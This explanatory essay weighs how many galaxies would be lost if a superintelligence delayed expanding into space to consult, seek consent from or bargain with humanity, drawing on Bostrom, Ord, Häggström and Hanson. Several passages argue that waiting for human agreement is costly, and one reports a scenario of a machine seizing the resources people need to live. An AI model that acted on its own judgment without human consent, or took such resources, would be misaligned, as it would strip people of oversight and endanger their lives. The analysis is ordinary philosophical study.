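# What it could cost the cosmic future if a superintelligence must first consult, get consent from or negotiate with humanity

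## What would a superintelligence be waiting for?

A superintelligence is a mind, usually described as artificial, that far outdoes the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Philosophers who write about such minds often suppose that one could settle space by sending machines to other stars, where they would build more machines and continue to other galaxies, until it had used whatever matter and energy it could reach. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are receding too fast for anything that leaves now to reach them, even at the speed of light. The galaxies it could still reach make up the reachable universe, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls the "affectable universe".

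Cosmic value is the value that would come from using the reachable universe as well as possible. On most views about what is good, this value is enormous. But humans live in the reachable universe and have some claim to a say before anyone uses it. A superintelligence that is ready to begin might therefore wait until it has heard from humanity. If it is safe, means well and would do the job properly, the only drawback of waiting is the delay, during which galaxies drift out of reach and stars burn with nobody using their light.

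### Doing right, and doing what people would want

Much of the discussion starts from chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what final goal to give a superintelligence. Programmers who wrote down their own best guess at morality would probably get it wrong, so he considers specifying the goal indirectly and leaving the machine to work out its content.

One candidate, which he calls moral rightness, is an instruction to do whatever is morally right. The hope is that a superintelligence would be better than people have been at finding out what that is. If there is no moral truth, the machine shuts itself down or switches to a fallback goal. In *Superintelligence 24*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2015) writes that if there are moral truths, this goal is better than its main rival, though it "may be terrible for us".

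That rival is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The machine works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were, and it acts on those idealised wishes where they broadly agree. Bostrom's second proposal, moral permissibility, combines the two ideas. The machine chooses the morally permissible act that best matches humanity's idealised wishes. It shuts down in an orderly way if the instruction has no clear meaning or if its makers did wrong in building it.

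How much say the second proposal gives people depends on which moral theory is true. If the true theory is undemanding, any act that respects a few basic constraints is permissible, and the choice among those acts can depend on what people want. If it is a maximising theory, only the best act is permissible, so people have hardly more say than under the first proposal.

Bostrom illustrates the danger with hedonistic consequentialism, the theory that an act is right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. If this theory is true and the machine knows it, the machine might convert the whole reachable universe into "hedonium", matter that does nothing except run computations that feel good. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the machine would probably take people apart too. They would lose more than an ordinary lifespan, since a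 friendly superintelligence could have given them far longer and richer lives.

He then offers a compromise. Let the machine have nearly everything, and set aside a preserve, "say the Milky Way", for humans and other animals. A hundred billion galaxies would still go to pleasure. The greatest good would shrink by about one part in a hundred billion, and people would get a whole galaxy in which their civilisations could last for billions of years. Bostrom leans towards this option himself, and thinks that someone can choose it while still giving morality great weight. (Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, denies this, on the ground that the pleasure elsewhere is no excuse for what the preserve forgoes.)

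### The time it takes to agree

Grace asked her reading group whether a "spatial compromise between morality and selfishness" was likely to be very good. Bostrom's calculation includes the space that humans would keep, but not the time it would take to ask them whether one galaxy is enough. He writes "Suppose that we agreed", and in his example the agreement takes no time.

The delay from discussion could easily lose more galaxies than the preserve sets aside. The reachable universe loses about 1.8 parts in ten billion for each year that expansion waits, or about eighteen galaxies on Bostrom's round count. At that rate, the loss would exceed the one-galaxy preserve within the first month, or within the first few months on lower counts of the reachable galaxies. Both amounts are minute fractions of the whole, but only the loss from delay keeps growing, and a discussion has no natural length.

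Neither of Bostrom's goals mentions waiting, but the machine could end up waiting for several reasons. The designers might add it as a rule. Even without such a rule, if it is wrong to remake people's surroundings without asking them, a machine that aimed to do right would work this out and ask. The hedonistic machine would find no such duty, since on its theory asking matters only for the pleasure and pain that follow. Under moral permissibility, people's idealised wishes might include a wish to decide in person before anything irreversible happens. Even a very good estimate of what people would agree to is not their agreement, just as a surgeon who feels sure of a patient's answer still has to ask.

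Bostrom comes close to this in an endnote. He concedes that building a machine of the first kind might itself be wrong, perhaps arrogant, especially since many people may disapprove. He suggests a condition: the machine acts only if its makers were right to build it, and otherwise turns itself off. Real people's disapproval then counts only as one consideration in the machine's reasoning. The machine needs no reply from anyone, so it doesn't have to wait. But if it concludes that its makers should have asked first, it shuts down permanently, and the good it would have done is lost.

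### Consulting, getting consent, bargaining

"Asking humanity" covers at least three procedures, and what can hold each of them up is different.

Consultation means asking people for their views without giving them power to stop the action. Bostrom describes a suitable device, an "oracle" that only answers questions. It could show people pictures of the planned future, figures for how many sentient beings would exist and how well the best and worst off would live, and biographies of a few typical inhabitants. Suppose the superintelligence shows all this to everyone on Earth, takes comments for twenty years, makes the changes it thinks it should and launches on the date it announced. The launch would go ahead even if a billion people objected. Only whoever sets the schedule could delay it, and that might be the superintelligence itself, if the comments gave it second thoughts or it wanted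 to ask again.

A consent requirement forbids an action until a stated set of people has agreed to it. Bostrom discusses a small one called ratification, in which a human reviewer looks at the oracle's forecast and may veto the plan. After a few vetoes, the whole project would end. His main reason for having a reviewer is to catch a catastrophic mistake, which would not apply to a machine that makes no such mistakes. The remaining reason would be that the decision belongs to the people it affects, but then it is hard to see why only one of them should have to agree.

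Anyone whose agreement is sought may be able to cause delay without doing anything, because nothing starts until there is agreement. A person who cannot decide, or whom nobody can find, holds things up as much as a person who refuses. One such person is enough under a unanimity rule, but not if a majority can decide. Bostrom saw a version of this problem in Yudkowsky's scheme, even though that scheme only models people's wishes. He warns that if the machine acts only where those wishes broadly agree, an "ungenerous blocking vote" could leave animals or digital minds without protection.

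In a negotiation, the parties offer each other shares or terms, and each may refuse. In negotiating over the preserve, for example, the superintelligence might offer the Milky Way, humanity's delegates might ask for the Andromeda galaxy as well, and the superintelligence might then offer half of Andromeda. Any party can cause delay, including the superintelligence, which could spend years refusing to give up half a galaxy while dozens of others become unreachable. People who favor the expansion can also cause delay, because withholding their agreement may improve their terms. A party that withholds agreement, whether on principle or for better terms, is usually called a holdout.

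Some disputes may have no settlement that both sides would accept. A reader in Grace's group liked the idea of dividing the galaxies between moral outlooks but noticed a case where it fails. Suppose one outlook values noble struggle, and the struggle involves more suffering than happiness. Someone who thinks only suffering matters will object to this wherever it happens, so giving them their own galaxy won't settle the dispute.

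### The case against waiting at all

The reason for impatience comes from Bostrom (2003), in what is usually called the astronomical-waste argument. Stars are burning now, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support lives worth living. Bostrom took the ten trillion or so stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, estimated how much computing power machines could draw from each, and divided by the amount needed to simulate a human mind. By this estimate, every second of delay forgoes about 10²⁹ lives. Counting only biological people, at ten billion per star, still gives more than ten trillion lives a second. If a good life has the same value whenever it is lived and however many other people exist, then speeding up expansion by one second seems to do more good than almost anything else a person could do. But Bostrom concluded that safety matters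 more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and arriving late loses little compared with never arriving. Cutting the risk of never arriving by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The EA Forum's page *Astronomical waste* observes that later writers tend to use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from expanding late. Once the superintelligence is safe, only the loss from delay remains, which makes the argument against waiting stronger than it was in 2003. Bostrom accepted delay for the sake of safety. When waiting no longer adds safety, someone who reasons purely from the number of good lives has no reason to wait for anybody, so a delay to get consent needs another justification. One possible justification is that the step is so hard to undo. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay about taking the Sun apart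 for its energy, suggests that a civilisation able to act as a single agent would feel the pull of astronomical waste but might still hold back from decisions it could not easily reverse.

People already alive may care more about their own remaining years than about distant galaxies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the separate decision of when to develop superintelligence in the first place, and calculates what would be best for these people. He finds that moving quickly is often best for them, even at a high risk of catastrophe.

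Matthew McRedmond applied the 2003 argument to consent in *The Astronomical Sacrifice Dilemma*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 11 March 2024. In his scenario, people build a superintelligence that does what they tell it, and they tell it to use the energy of the reachable universe to create as much human value as possible. The early stages of expansion need resources, and the nearest ones keep people on Earth alive, so a machine that followed its instruction faithfully might take them. McRedmond later found that the AI researcher Kaj Sotala had already raised the same scenario in a footnote.

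A superintelligence could spare people by uploading them, which means copying their minds into computers, and a decent one would presumably get their permission first. McRedmond compares the time this would take with Bostrom's figure of 10²⁹ lives forgone per second of delay. At that rate, a delay of a tenth of an attosecond (10⁻¹⁹ seconds) forgoes about as many lives as there are people on Earth, and nobody could ask for or give consent that fast. He concludes that even for someone who thinks consent is enormously important, the loss from waiting for it grows every second. He does not say that the machine should skip asking, and leaves that choice to the reader.

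The arithmetic is fine, but nothing anybody does takes as little as a tenth of an attosecond. McRedmond admits in a footnote that the uploading would take longer, and so would launching the first probe. Every step of the project would count as a catastrophe, so this measure gives no reason to cut consent in particular. A fairer measure would be the share of everything reachable that is lost because getting people's agreement delays the expansion. By that measure, each second of delay loses about six parts in a billion billion.

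His point that more is lost the longer the wait lasts is harder to answer. Unless consent is worth as much as cosmic value itself, it can justify only a limited delay, however long. One of McRedmond's readers raised a similar worry from the other side, that a civilisation which always sacrifices the present to a vaster future never gets to enjoy any of its futures. McRedmond replied that the reachable universe is finite, and so is the time before its energy runs down, so there must be a last and largest future at which the sacrifices stop. Waiting has no such end until nothing remains to be reached. How long can a superintelligence wait for humanity's answer before the delay loses a serious part of cosmic value, and which ways of asking will reliably finish sooner?

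## How much is lost for each year of waiting?

The yearly loss depends on how far a traveller who leaves today could ever get. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates this distance using the standard model of cosmology, in which an unexplained "dark energy" of constant strength accelerates the universe's expansion. At the speed of light, the traveller could reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe.

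### Why the reachable universe shrinks

Galaxies move apart because the space between them is stretching. Gravity holds each galaxy together and binds the Milky Way to the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group, but everything well outside that group is receding. To track what a traveller can reach, cosmologists use comoving distances, which leave out the stretching. The comoving distance between two galaxies is the distance between them today, so it stays almost constant as space expands.

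Light slows down on the map. A beam that leaves now crosses one light year of it in the first year. Once space has stretched to twice its present size, each light year of the map has become two real ones, and the beam needs two years to cross it. If a(t) is the size of space at time t relative to its size today, the beam's progress in a year is 1/a(t) light years. Adding up the progress of every future year gives the greatest distance it can ever cover:

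r = ∫ dt / a(t), from the moment of departure to the end of time

With constant dark energy, the universe's scale factor a(t) eventually doubles every 12 billion years. The comoving distance a traveler covers each year shrinks so fast that even an endless journey covers only a finite distance, 16.5 billion light years for a departure today.

A beam that leaves a year late makes the same progress in every later year and misses only the first, which was worth one light year. The radius of the reachable sphere is therefore one light year shorter. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so for small changes the sphere loses three times as large a share of its volume as of its radius:

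share lost per year ≈ 3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 in ten billion

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. They lie at the far edge of the sphere. By the same formula, a beam leaving today would take about 400 billion years to reach the galaxies that would be lost by waiting a year. All nearer galaxies could still be reached, a little later.

### From a century to ten billion years

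For waits of up to a few million years, multiplying the yearly rate by the number of years is accurate enough. Over billions of years, this method greatly overestimates the loss, and implies that the whole sphere would be gone after 5.5 billion years. Fewer galaxies are actually lost each year as time passes, because the sphere is getting smaller and its radius shrinks by only 1/a(t) light years a year, which is less than one once space has stretched.

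The share of what remains that is lost each year at time t is 3 / (a(t) × r(t)), where a(t) × r(t) is the distance to the edge in light years at that time, including the expansion of space. That distance is 16.5 billion light years today, and by Ord's figures it never rises above about 17.3 billion. Each year therefore removes almost the same share of what remains, which halves about every 3.9 billion years.

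The table follows from Ord's formula and his values for the contents and expansion rate of the universe. The galaxy numbers use his unrounded count of 17.5 billion.

| Wait | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 300 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 3,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.018% | 3 million |
| 10 million years | 0.18% | 30 million |
| 100 million years | 1.8% | 300 million |
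| 1 billion years | 16.6% | 2.9 billion |
| 3.9 billion years | 50% | 8.8 billion |
| 10 billion years | 83% | 14.5 billion |

Ord's own table gives rounder figures for the longest waits, with about 20% lost after a billion years and 80% after ten billion. After roughly 150 billion years, even the nearest galaxies outside the Local Group would be out of reach.

A century spent collecting everyone's agreement would lose about two parts in a hundred million. A process as long as recorded history, about five thousand years, would lose about one part in a million.

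If three galaxies are lost each year, setting aside Bostrom's one-galaxy preserve loses about as much as waiting four months. That assumes an average galaxy, and the Milky Way is larger than average. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, count it as about a thousand average galaxies, since it has around a hundred billion stars and they put the average at a hundred million. The preserve would then be as large a loss as three centuries of waiting. Ord's estimate of the number of stars implies much bigger average galaxies. On his lowest count, 10²¹ stars, the reachable universe loses about 180 billion stars a year, so setting aside the Milky Way would lose as many stars as waiting less than seven months.

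### Two earlier estimates

Bostrom's 2003 figure of 10²⁹ lives forgone per second counts the lives that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster could have supported during a delay. It can't be compared directly with 1.8 parts in ten billion, because it doesn't include any galaxies going out of reach. The supercluster is close by and will stay reachable for tens of billions of years. If each of its 10¹³ stars can power 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

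Dividing his number by the total number of lives the stars could support gives the share lost. If the stars could support those minds for ten billion years, a century's delay loses one part in a hundred million of that total, however many minds there are. This is about half of what the expansion of space removes in the same century. Whether a share is the right way to measure the loss is a separate question.

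Bostrom compares proportions when he says that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, and Ord's rate supports a longer delay. At that rate, the reachable universe takes about 55 million years to shrink by 1%, so a percentage point is worth at least that much delay. It is worth about twice as much if the chance of success starts at 50%, because going from 50% to 51% is a relative gain of 2%.

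The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar rate without any detailed cosmology in *Astronomical waste*, a 2013 post on his blog Rational Altruist. He argued that because the universe is about ten billion years old, it would be surprising if natural processes were destroying its potential much faster than one part in ten billion a year. If they had been doing so all along, hardly anything would be left. Ord's rate is nearly twice Christiano's, which is close enough for an argument about orders of magnitude. The argument's weakness is that it provides little evidence about processes that began recently for some reason connected with the rise of intelligent life, such as other civilisations starting to expand.

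### Starlight and slow probes

The rate of 1.8 in ten billion includes only losses from the expansion of space. Stars in the galaxies that remain reachable are also burning their fuel. Ord thinks this loss would be insignificant for a civilisation that could get energy from matter more efficiently. All the light that stars will ever emit carries away less than 0.1% of their mass, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light.

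By his figures, the stars of the reachable universe together emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or 1.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules a year. Feeding them to black holes would yield about 5 × 10⁶⁶ joules, even on the lowest count of stars. Leaving starlight unused for a year therefore wastes about 2.5 parts in ten trillion of that energy, roughly 1/700 of the share of galaxies that the expansion removes.

If starlight were the only usable energy, the starlight lost by waiting would matter more. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so each year uses up one part in ten billion of its light. Adding that to the loss from expansion would raise the yearly loss by about half. Even this is probably too high, since 95% of stars outlast the Sun, as Hanson and colleagues note, and the smallest burn for trillions of years. Far more light would also be wasted during the journey than during any plausible negotiation,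 since reaching just the nearer half of the reachable galaxies takes 30 billion years at the speed of light.

A civilisation may even have reason to use the energy late, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy when the surroundings are colder, and the universe is cooling. Ord describes a strategy of gathering resources and then waiting more than a trillion years before computing with them, though other researchers have questioned it. A civilisation that followed this strategy could wait to use its galaxies, but it would still have reason to reach them before they recede too far.

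Real probes would be slower than light, so they could reach less of the universe, but each year of delay would lose the same share of what they could reach. At a tenth of the speed of light, the reachable radius is a tenth as long and the volume a thousandth as large, but a year's delay also shortens the radius by only a tenth of a light year instead of a full one. Ord finds that the share lost stays roughly the same for any speed down to about 2% of light speed. Below that, the positions of the nearest galaxies start to matter, and a probe slower than about 0.2% of light speed may never leave the Milky Way.

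Waiting can be worthwhile if it leads to faster probes. The reachable volume grows with the cube of the probes' speed, so a speed increase of one part in 16.5 billion would make up for a year's delay. A thousand years of talks would require an increase of six parts in a hundred million. Such gains are possible only if the superintelligence still has something to learn about building probes.

### If dark energy is fading

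The calculation assumes that dark energy stays constant, but recent observations have put that in doubt. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, and its early results suggest that dark energy is getting weaker. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes sharp disagreement over these results. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is "very convinced", but the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data, although the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000.

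The evidence that dark energy changes over time is weaker in *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), a later analysis that adds measurements of hydrogen gas in the distant universe. Changing dark energy fits the data better than constant dark energy by 3.2 standard deviations with supernova data and 2.7 without. If dark energy were constant, a preference at least this strong would appear by chance roughly 1 time in 700 with supernova data and 1 time in 140 without.

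Fading dark energy would in most cases reduce the loss from each year of waiting. If the expansion accelerates less, light can travel farther, so the one light year of reach lost by waiting a year is a smaller share of the total. If the acceleration stops for good and space keeps expanding, Ord's limit disappears and no galaxy is permanently out of reach, though a late traveller might find less there to use.

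The exceptions are futures in which the universe ends. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) fitted one particular model of fading dark energy to the observations and found a 93.8% preference for a future in which the energy of empty space turns negative, which may cause the universe to collapse. If dark energy instead grew stronger, it could tear galaxies and atoms apart at a definite date, known as the Big Rip.

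Either ending would give travellers a deadline, which would shorten the distance they could cover and so raise the fraction lost for each year of waiting. If the end came in ten billion years, light could cover roughly seven to ten billion light years before then. Losing one of those light years would shrink the reachable volume by three or four parts in ten billion, about double Ord's rate.

### Rivals for the same galaxies

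Other civilisations could raise the yearly loss much more. Hanson and colleagues call a civilisation "loud" or "grabby" if it spreads fast, lasts long and visibly changes the regions it occupies. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume.

Hanson and colleagues start from how early humans seem to have appeared. Advanced life probably has to evolve through several very unlikely steps. If there are n of these steps, the chance that life has completed them all by time t grows as t to the power n. With six steps, their middle estimate, doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 64. Since many stars will burn for trillions of years, almost all advanced life should arrive long after today, unless planets around long-lived stars are nearly useless for life. To explain why we are early, they propose that grabby civilisations set a deadline. These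 civilisations will soon fill the universe, and a species like ours cannot arise in a region that one of them already holds, so any species that sees an empty universe must have come early.

We see no expanding civilizations in the sky, which suggests that any that exist spread quickly. Slow expanders would show up as huge patches, many larger than the full Moon. Civilizations that spread at more than about half the speed of light arrive not long after their light does, so they have already taken most of the places from which one could see them.

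On this model, humanity's descendants would meet another civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, at most about 0.15% of the 20 billion in Ord's sphere. Humanity would have far fewer galaxies to gain, and would lose a larger share of them with each year of waiting.

Suppose a rival is already expanding towards Earth, and that probes leaving Earth now at the same speed would meet it after T years. If the probes leave a year late, the rival gains a year's travel. The two sides close the remaining gap together, so they meet half a year's travel nearer to Earth. The delay therefore shrinks the radius of Earth's territory by a fraction 1/(2T) and, if rivals surround it at similar distances, its volume by about 3/(2T).

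| Time until the probes meet a rival | Lost per year | Lost in a century | Wait that loses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 1.8 in ten billion | 0.000002% | 55 million years |
| 2 billion years | 7.5 in ten billion | 0.0000075% | 13 million years |
| 200 million years | 75 in ten billion | 0.000075% | 1.3 million years |
| 6 million years | 2,500 in ten billion | 0.0025% | 40,000 years |

In Hanson and colleagues' main range, rivals make the loss rate about 4 to 40 times higher. The last row shows an unlucky case from a version of their model with twelve hard steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, where 1% of grabby civilisations meet a neighbour within 6 million years of setting out. All the rows with rivals probably overstate the loss somewhat, because T is the time to the nearest rival and rivals in other directions are farther away.

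Even in the unlucky case, centuries of consultation would lose very little, but a hundred thousand years would lose about 2.5%. Rivals can also take resources that the expansion of space would never put out of reach. The nearest rival arrives at Earth after 2T years, and a superintelligence still waiting for permission then might have nothing left to use, not even the Milky Way.

All of this depends on whether the rivals exist. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), an earlier model by S. Jay Olson, treats the rate at which such civilisations arise as vastly more uncertain than their speed. Hanson and colleagues narrow that rate down by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin, but one example is weak support for that assumption. If there are no rivals within reach, the first row applies.

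According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), machines might spread without visibly transforming galaxies, which would make an empty-looking sky weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Ord describes how a civilisation could also hide on purpose, by delaying any conspicuous activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer escape the region the civilisation was going to settle. Outsiders would notice nothing until the civilisation arrived.

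A galaxy taken by a rival may still hold value, even though the superintelligence can no longer use it. If the rival fills it with good lives, little cosmic value may be lost and the table's figures are far too high, but they are too low if the rival fills it with misery.

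## Is a small fraction of an astronomical value a small loss?

Waiting a century puts about 300 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies permanently out of reach, or two parts in a hundred million. By Ord's lowest count of stars, those 300 galaxies hold 18 trillion stars, as many as 180 Milky Ways. The loss looks negligible or immense depending on whether it is measured as a share of the total or as a number of stars.

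Bostrom defends the Milky Way preserve on the ground that it would reduce the greatest good very little "in fractional terms". Häggström replies that keeping the preserve changes nothing outside the Milky Way, so the other hundred billion galaxies are irrelevant to how good or bad the decision is. He supposes that the Milky Way could hold either 10²⁴ beings who thrive for trillions of years or 10⁴⁵ beings who are happier still. He argues that choosing the smaller number would be far worse than any other immoral act in the planet's history. In a footnote, he compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

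The murder comparison shows that the loss of a tiny share can be very serious. One person is about 1.2 parts in ten billion of the present population, which is less than the share of the reachable universe lost each year. But murder is wrong largely because of what it does to the victim, and the people who might have lived in a lost galaxy never exist to suffer the loss. Häggström's main argument works without a victim because it assumes only that values add up, so that one galaxy's contribution doesn't depend on how many others there are.

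The same disagreement applies to waiting, since someone who reasons as Bostrom does can treat a century of consultation as a negligible loss, while Häggström's reasoning requires counting the 18 trillion stars lost to the delay. At Bostrom's figure of ten billion biological people per star, these could support about 2 × 10²³ people at any one time. With 8.2 billion people to consult, the loss per person consulted is 2,200 stars, or room for 22 trillion people.

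Bostrom claimed only that someone who keeps the Milky Way may still be giving morality great weight. People often judge generosity by the share given away. A billionaire who gives away all but a million dollars has shown great concern for others, even though the last million could have saved lives too. The exchange rate makes keeping the Milky Way look less generous, since whoever chooses this prefers each of the 10²⁴ lives there to 10²¹ happier ones. Häggström admits that he would like to keep the Milky Way too, and that he might accept the argument from fractions if the choice were his.

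### Comparing a delay with a risk

Fractions are the right measure for one purpose, which is comparing a delay with a change in the odds. Suppose a launch today has a chance p of succeeding and would then achieve a fraction q of cosmic value, V. Its expected value is p × q × V. After a wait of T years, the chance and the quality may have changed to p′ and q′, while V has shrunk at the loss rate, r. Waiting is better if

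p′ × q′ × V × (1 − rT) > p × q × V

V cancels, so its size doesn't matter. For waits of up to a few million years, the condition is that waiting improves p × q by a larger fraction than rT.

For a century's delay, rT is about one part in 55 million. If the launch would otherwise be almost certain to succeed, removing a one-in-55-million chance of total failure makes up for the delay. If the launch had only a 50% chance of success, removing a one-in-110-million chance would be enough. Suppose consultation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a mistake that would have spoiled 1% of the value. The expected gain is one part in 100,000, which justifies a wait of 55,000 years, provided the wait itself is safe. If the nearest rival civilisation is 200 million years away, a century's delay has to bring an improvement of one part in 1.3 million, which is still very little.

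Häggström's way of counting gives the same answer. Losing eighteen trillion stars would be an enormous loss, and if values add up, a one-in-55-million chance of losing everything would be equally bad.

Both good and bad arguments can meet a threshold this low. Nobody can estimate a chance of one in 55 million, and a century of discussion could make a plan worse as well as better. People might insist on a worse plan, or a faction might use the time to take control of the superintelligence. The net effect of the discussion, including these risks, has to be positive.

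The quality of the outcome can matter far more than the delay. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes between raising the expected value of the future by making catastrophe less likely and raising it by making the future better if no catastrophe happens. In one of its examples, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero but make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable, for a net loss of about 4%. Waiting 200 million years would lose less, so a quick agreement on poor terms can lose far more value than a good one that takes ten thousand years. The article also lists delays that might improve the future, including a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and more time for moral reflection before any irreversible decision.

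But if the superintelligence is already safe and already has the best plan, waiting cannot raise p or q, and by the break-even rule even a day is too long. Waiting a century would lose 18 trillion stars, and the fact that many more remain does not excuse the loss. Anyone who still wants to wait must think that people's right to a say justifies losing those stars. In practice, though, nobody could be sure to within one part in 55 million that a machine had nothing to learn from the people it asked.

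A late start also delays everything that happens in the remaining galaxies by a century. Whether this is a further loss depends on whether the end is delayed too. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* examines the reverse case, in which progress comes a year early. If the end of humanity also comes a year early, people have merely skipped one year at their present quality of life. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that both starts and ends a century late loses nothing from the delay. A civilisation that lives on stored energy is roughly in this position, because it ends when the energy runs out.

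If the universe ended on a fixed date, the delay would take a century off the end, when civilisation might be at its best. That loss would not grow with the length of the future, which is why *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* finds that bringing progress forward can seldom compete with reducing the risk of extinction. The loss of a galaxy does grow, because the galaxy would have supported lives for as long as civilisation lasted.

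### If each further galaxy adds less

Häggström's argument fails if an extra galaxy is worth less when there are many others, and ordinary intuition suggests that it is. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. Intuitively, such a world already has a good part of the value of the best possible future. Hardly anyone would trade a guarantee of it for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

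Suppose value grows with the square root of the number of galaxies. The 20-billionth galaxy then adds only about 1/280,000 as much value as the first. The 300 galaxies lost by waiting a century would together add about a thousandth as much as the first, and the share of value lost is half the share of galaxies lost. If value instead has an upper limit that one well-run galaxy would nearly reach, even waiting ten billion years would lose almost no value, although it would put 83% of the galaxies out of reach.

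On views of this kind, what a galaxy adds depends on how much value there is already, so ancient societies and alien civilisations affect what it is best to do today, which *Beyond Existential Risk* considers absurd. The reassurance about waiting may also disappear. If the universe contains a great many other civilisations, everything that humanity's descendants could add is a small change to the total, and any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a small enough stretch. Someone who believed in an upper limit on value would then value the galaxies about equally, and a century's delay would again lose two parts in a hundred million of what they could add.

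There is probably no corresponding limit on how bad things can get. The article suggests that a hell ten times as large as a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain would be about ten times as bad. If the common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future, and roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, the worst possible future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. A delay that cut the chance of that future by one in 10²² would be worth as much as the utopia, and the galaxies lost to the delay would hardly matter. One reason to doubt these premises is that they also imply human extinction might be good, because almost any chance of the worst future would outweigh the utopia.

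Limits are more plausible for what people want for themselves. Economists sometimes model a person's preferences as the sum of a selfish part, in which each extra unit of wealth adds less than the last, and a moral part, in which each extra unit adds about the same. In this model, very rich people with even a weak moral preference would spend nearly all their additional wealth on moral aims. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that some selfish wants have no obvious limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect as many galaxies as possible. Still, the people a superintelligence consults may lose little of what they want for themselves during a long discussion, even if the loss is very large for someone who wants the greatest total good.

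### If later benefits count for less

A party that discounts the future values a benefit less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a launch a century from now is worth 5% as much as the same launch today. At 1% it is worth 37% as much, and at 0.1% about 90%. At any rate above 1.8 in ten billion a year, discounting reduces the value of a delayed launch more than the retreat of the galaxies does.

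Discounting also makes the galaxies nearly worthless. Even light would take 400 billion years to reach the ones lost by waiting a year, and at 3% a year, a benefit only a thousand years away already counts for one seven-trillionth of its full value. Even if probes spread at almost the speed of light and value grew with the volume they had settled, nearly all the discounted value would come from the first three centuries. Someone who discounts at this rate therefore has reason to hurry, but almost entirely for the sake of what happens within three hundred light years of Earth.

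### Deaths during the wait

On many moral views, nobody is worse off for never having been born. Philosophers call a view person-affecting if it counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist in any case. If such a view is right, leaving galaxies empty is no loss to anyone who might have lived there. The main harm from waiting may instead be that people die while the superintelligence waits for their answer.

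The data in Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, put deaths in 2025 at 63 million, in a population of 8.2 billion. That is 0.77% of humanity in a year, about 40 million times the share of the reachable universe lost in the same time. At the 2025 rate, about 1.3 billion people would die during a twenty-year comment period, and more if yearly deaths rise as the United Nations projects. After a century, almost none of the people asked would be alive to see the result.

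Bostrom considered the person-affecting view in his 2003 paper. If nobody now alive will live to benefit from the settlement of space, extinction is bad on this view mainly because it would cut some six billion lives short by perhaps forty years each, a disaster he compared in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought some people now alive might well live long enough to benefit, for instance through advances in medicine. They would have an enormous amount to gain, so both the safety and the speed of the transition would matter a great deal to them.

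### Bostrom's model of when to launch

His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out in detail for the decision of when people should launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone, given that research makes it safer over time. It does not cover a safe superintelligence waiting for permission to settle space.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching at once and never launching. People now alive have about forty years left on average, which is global life expectancy minus the median age, rounded. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

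(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If the superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People who can choose the launch date gain from waiting another year as long as the reduction in risk is expected to save more lives than would be lost by waiting. Bostrom assumes that one person in forty dies each year before the launch. If the initial risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the risk after 9.4 years is about 19%, and another year would reduce it by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, each of whom would have had an 81% chance of surviving the launch. That loss is also about two points, so the best time to launch is after 9.4 years.

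These are some of the best waits in the model when people count future years at full value:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
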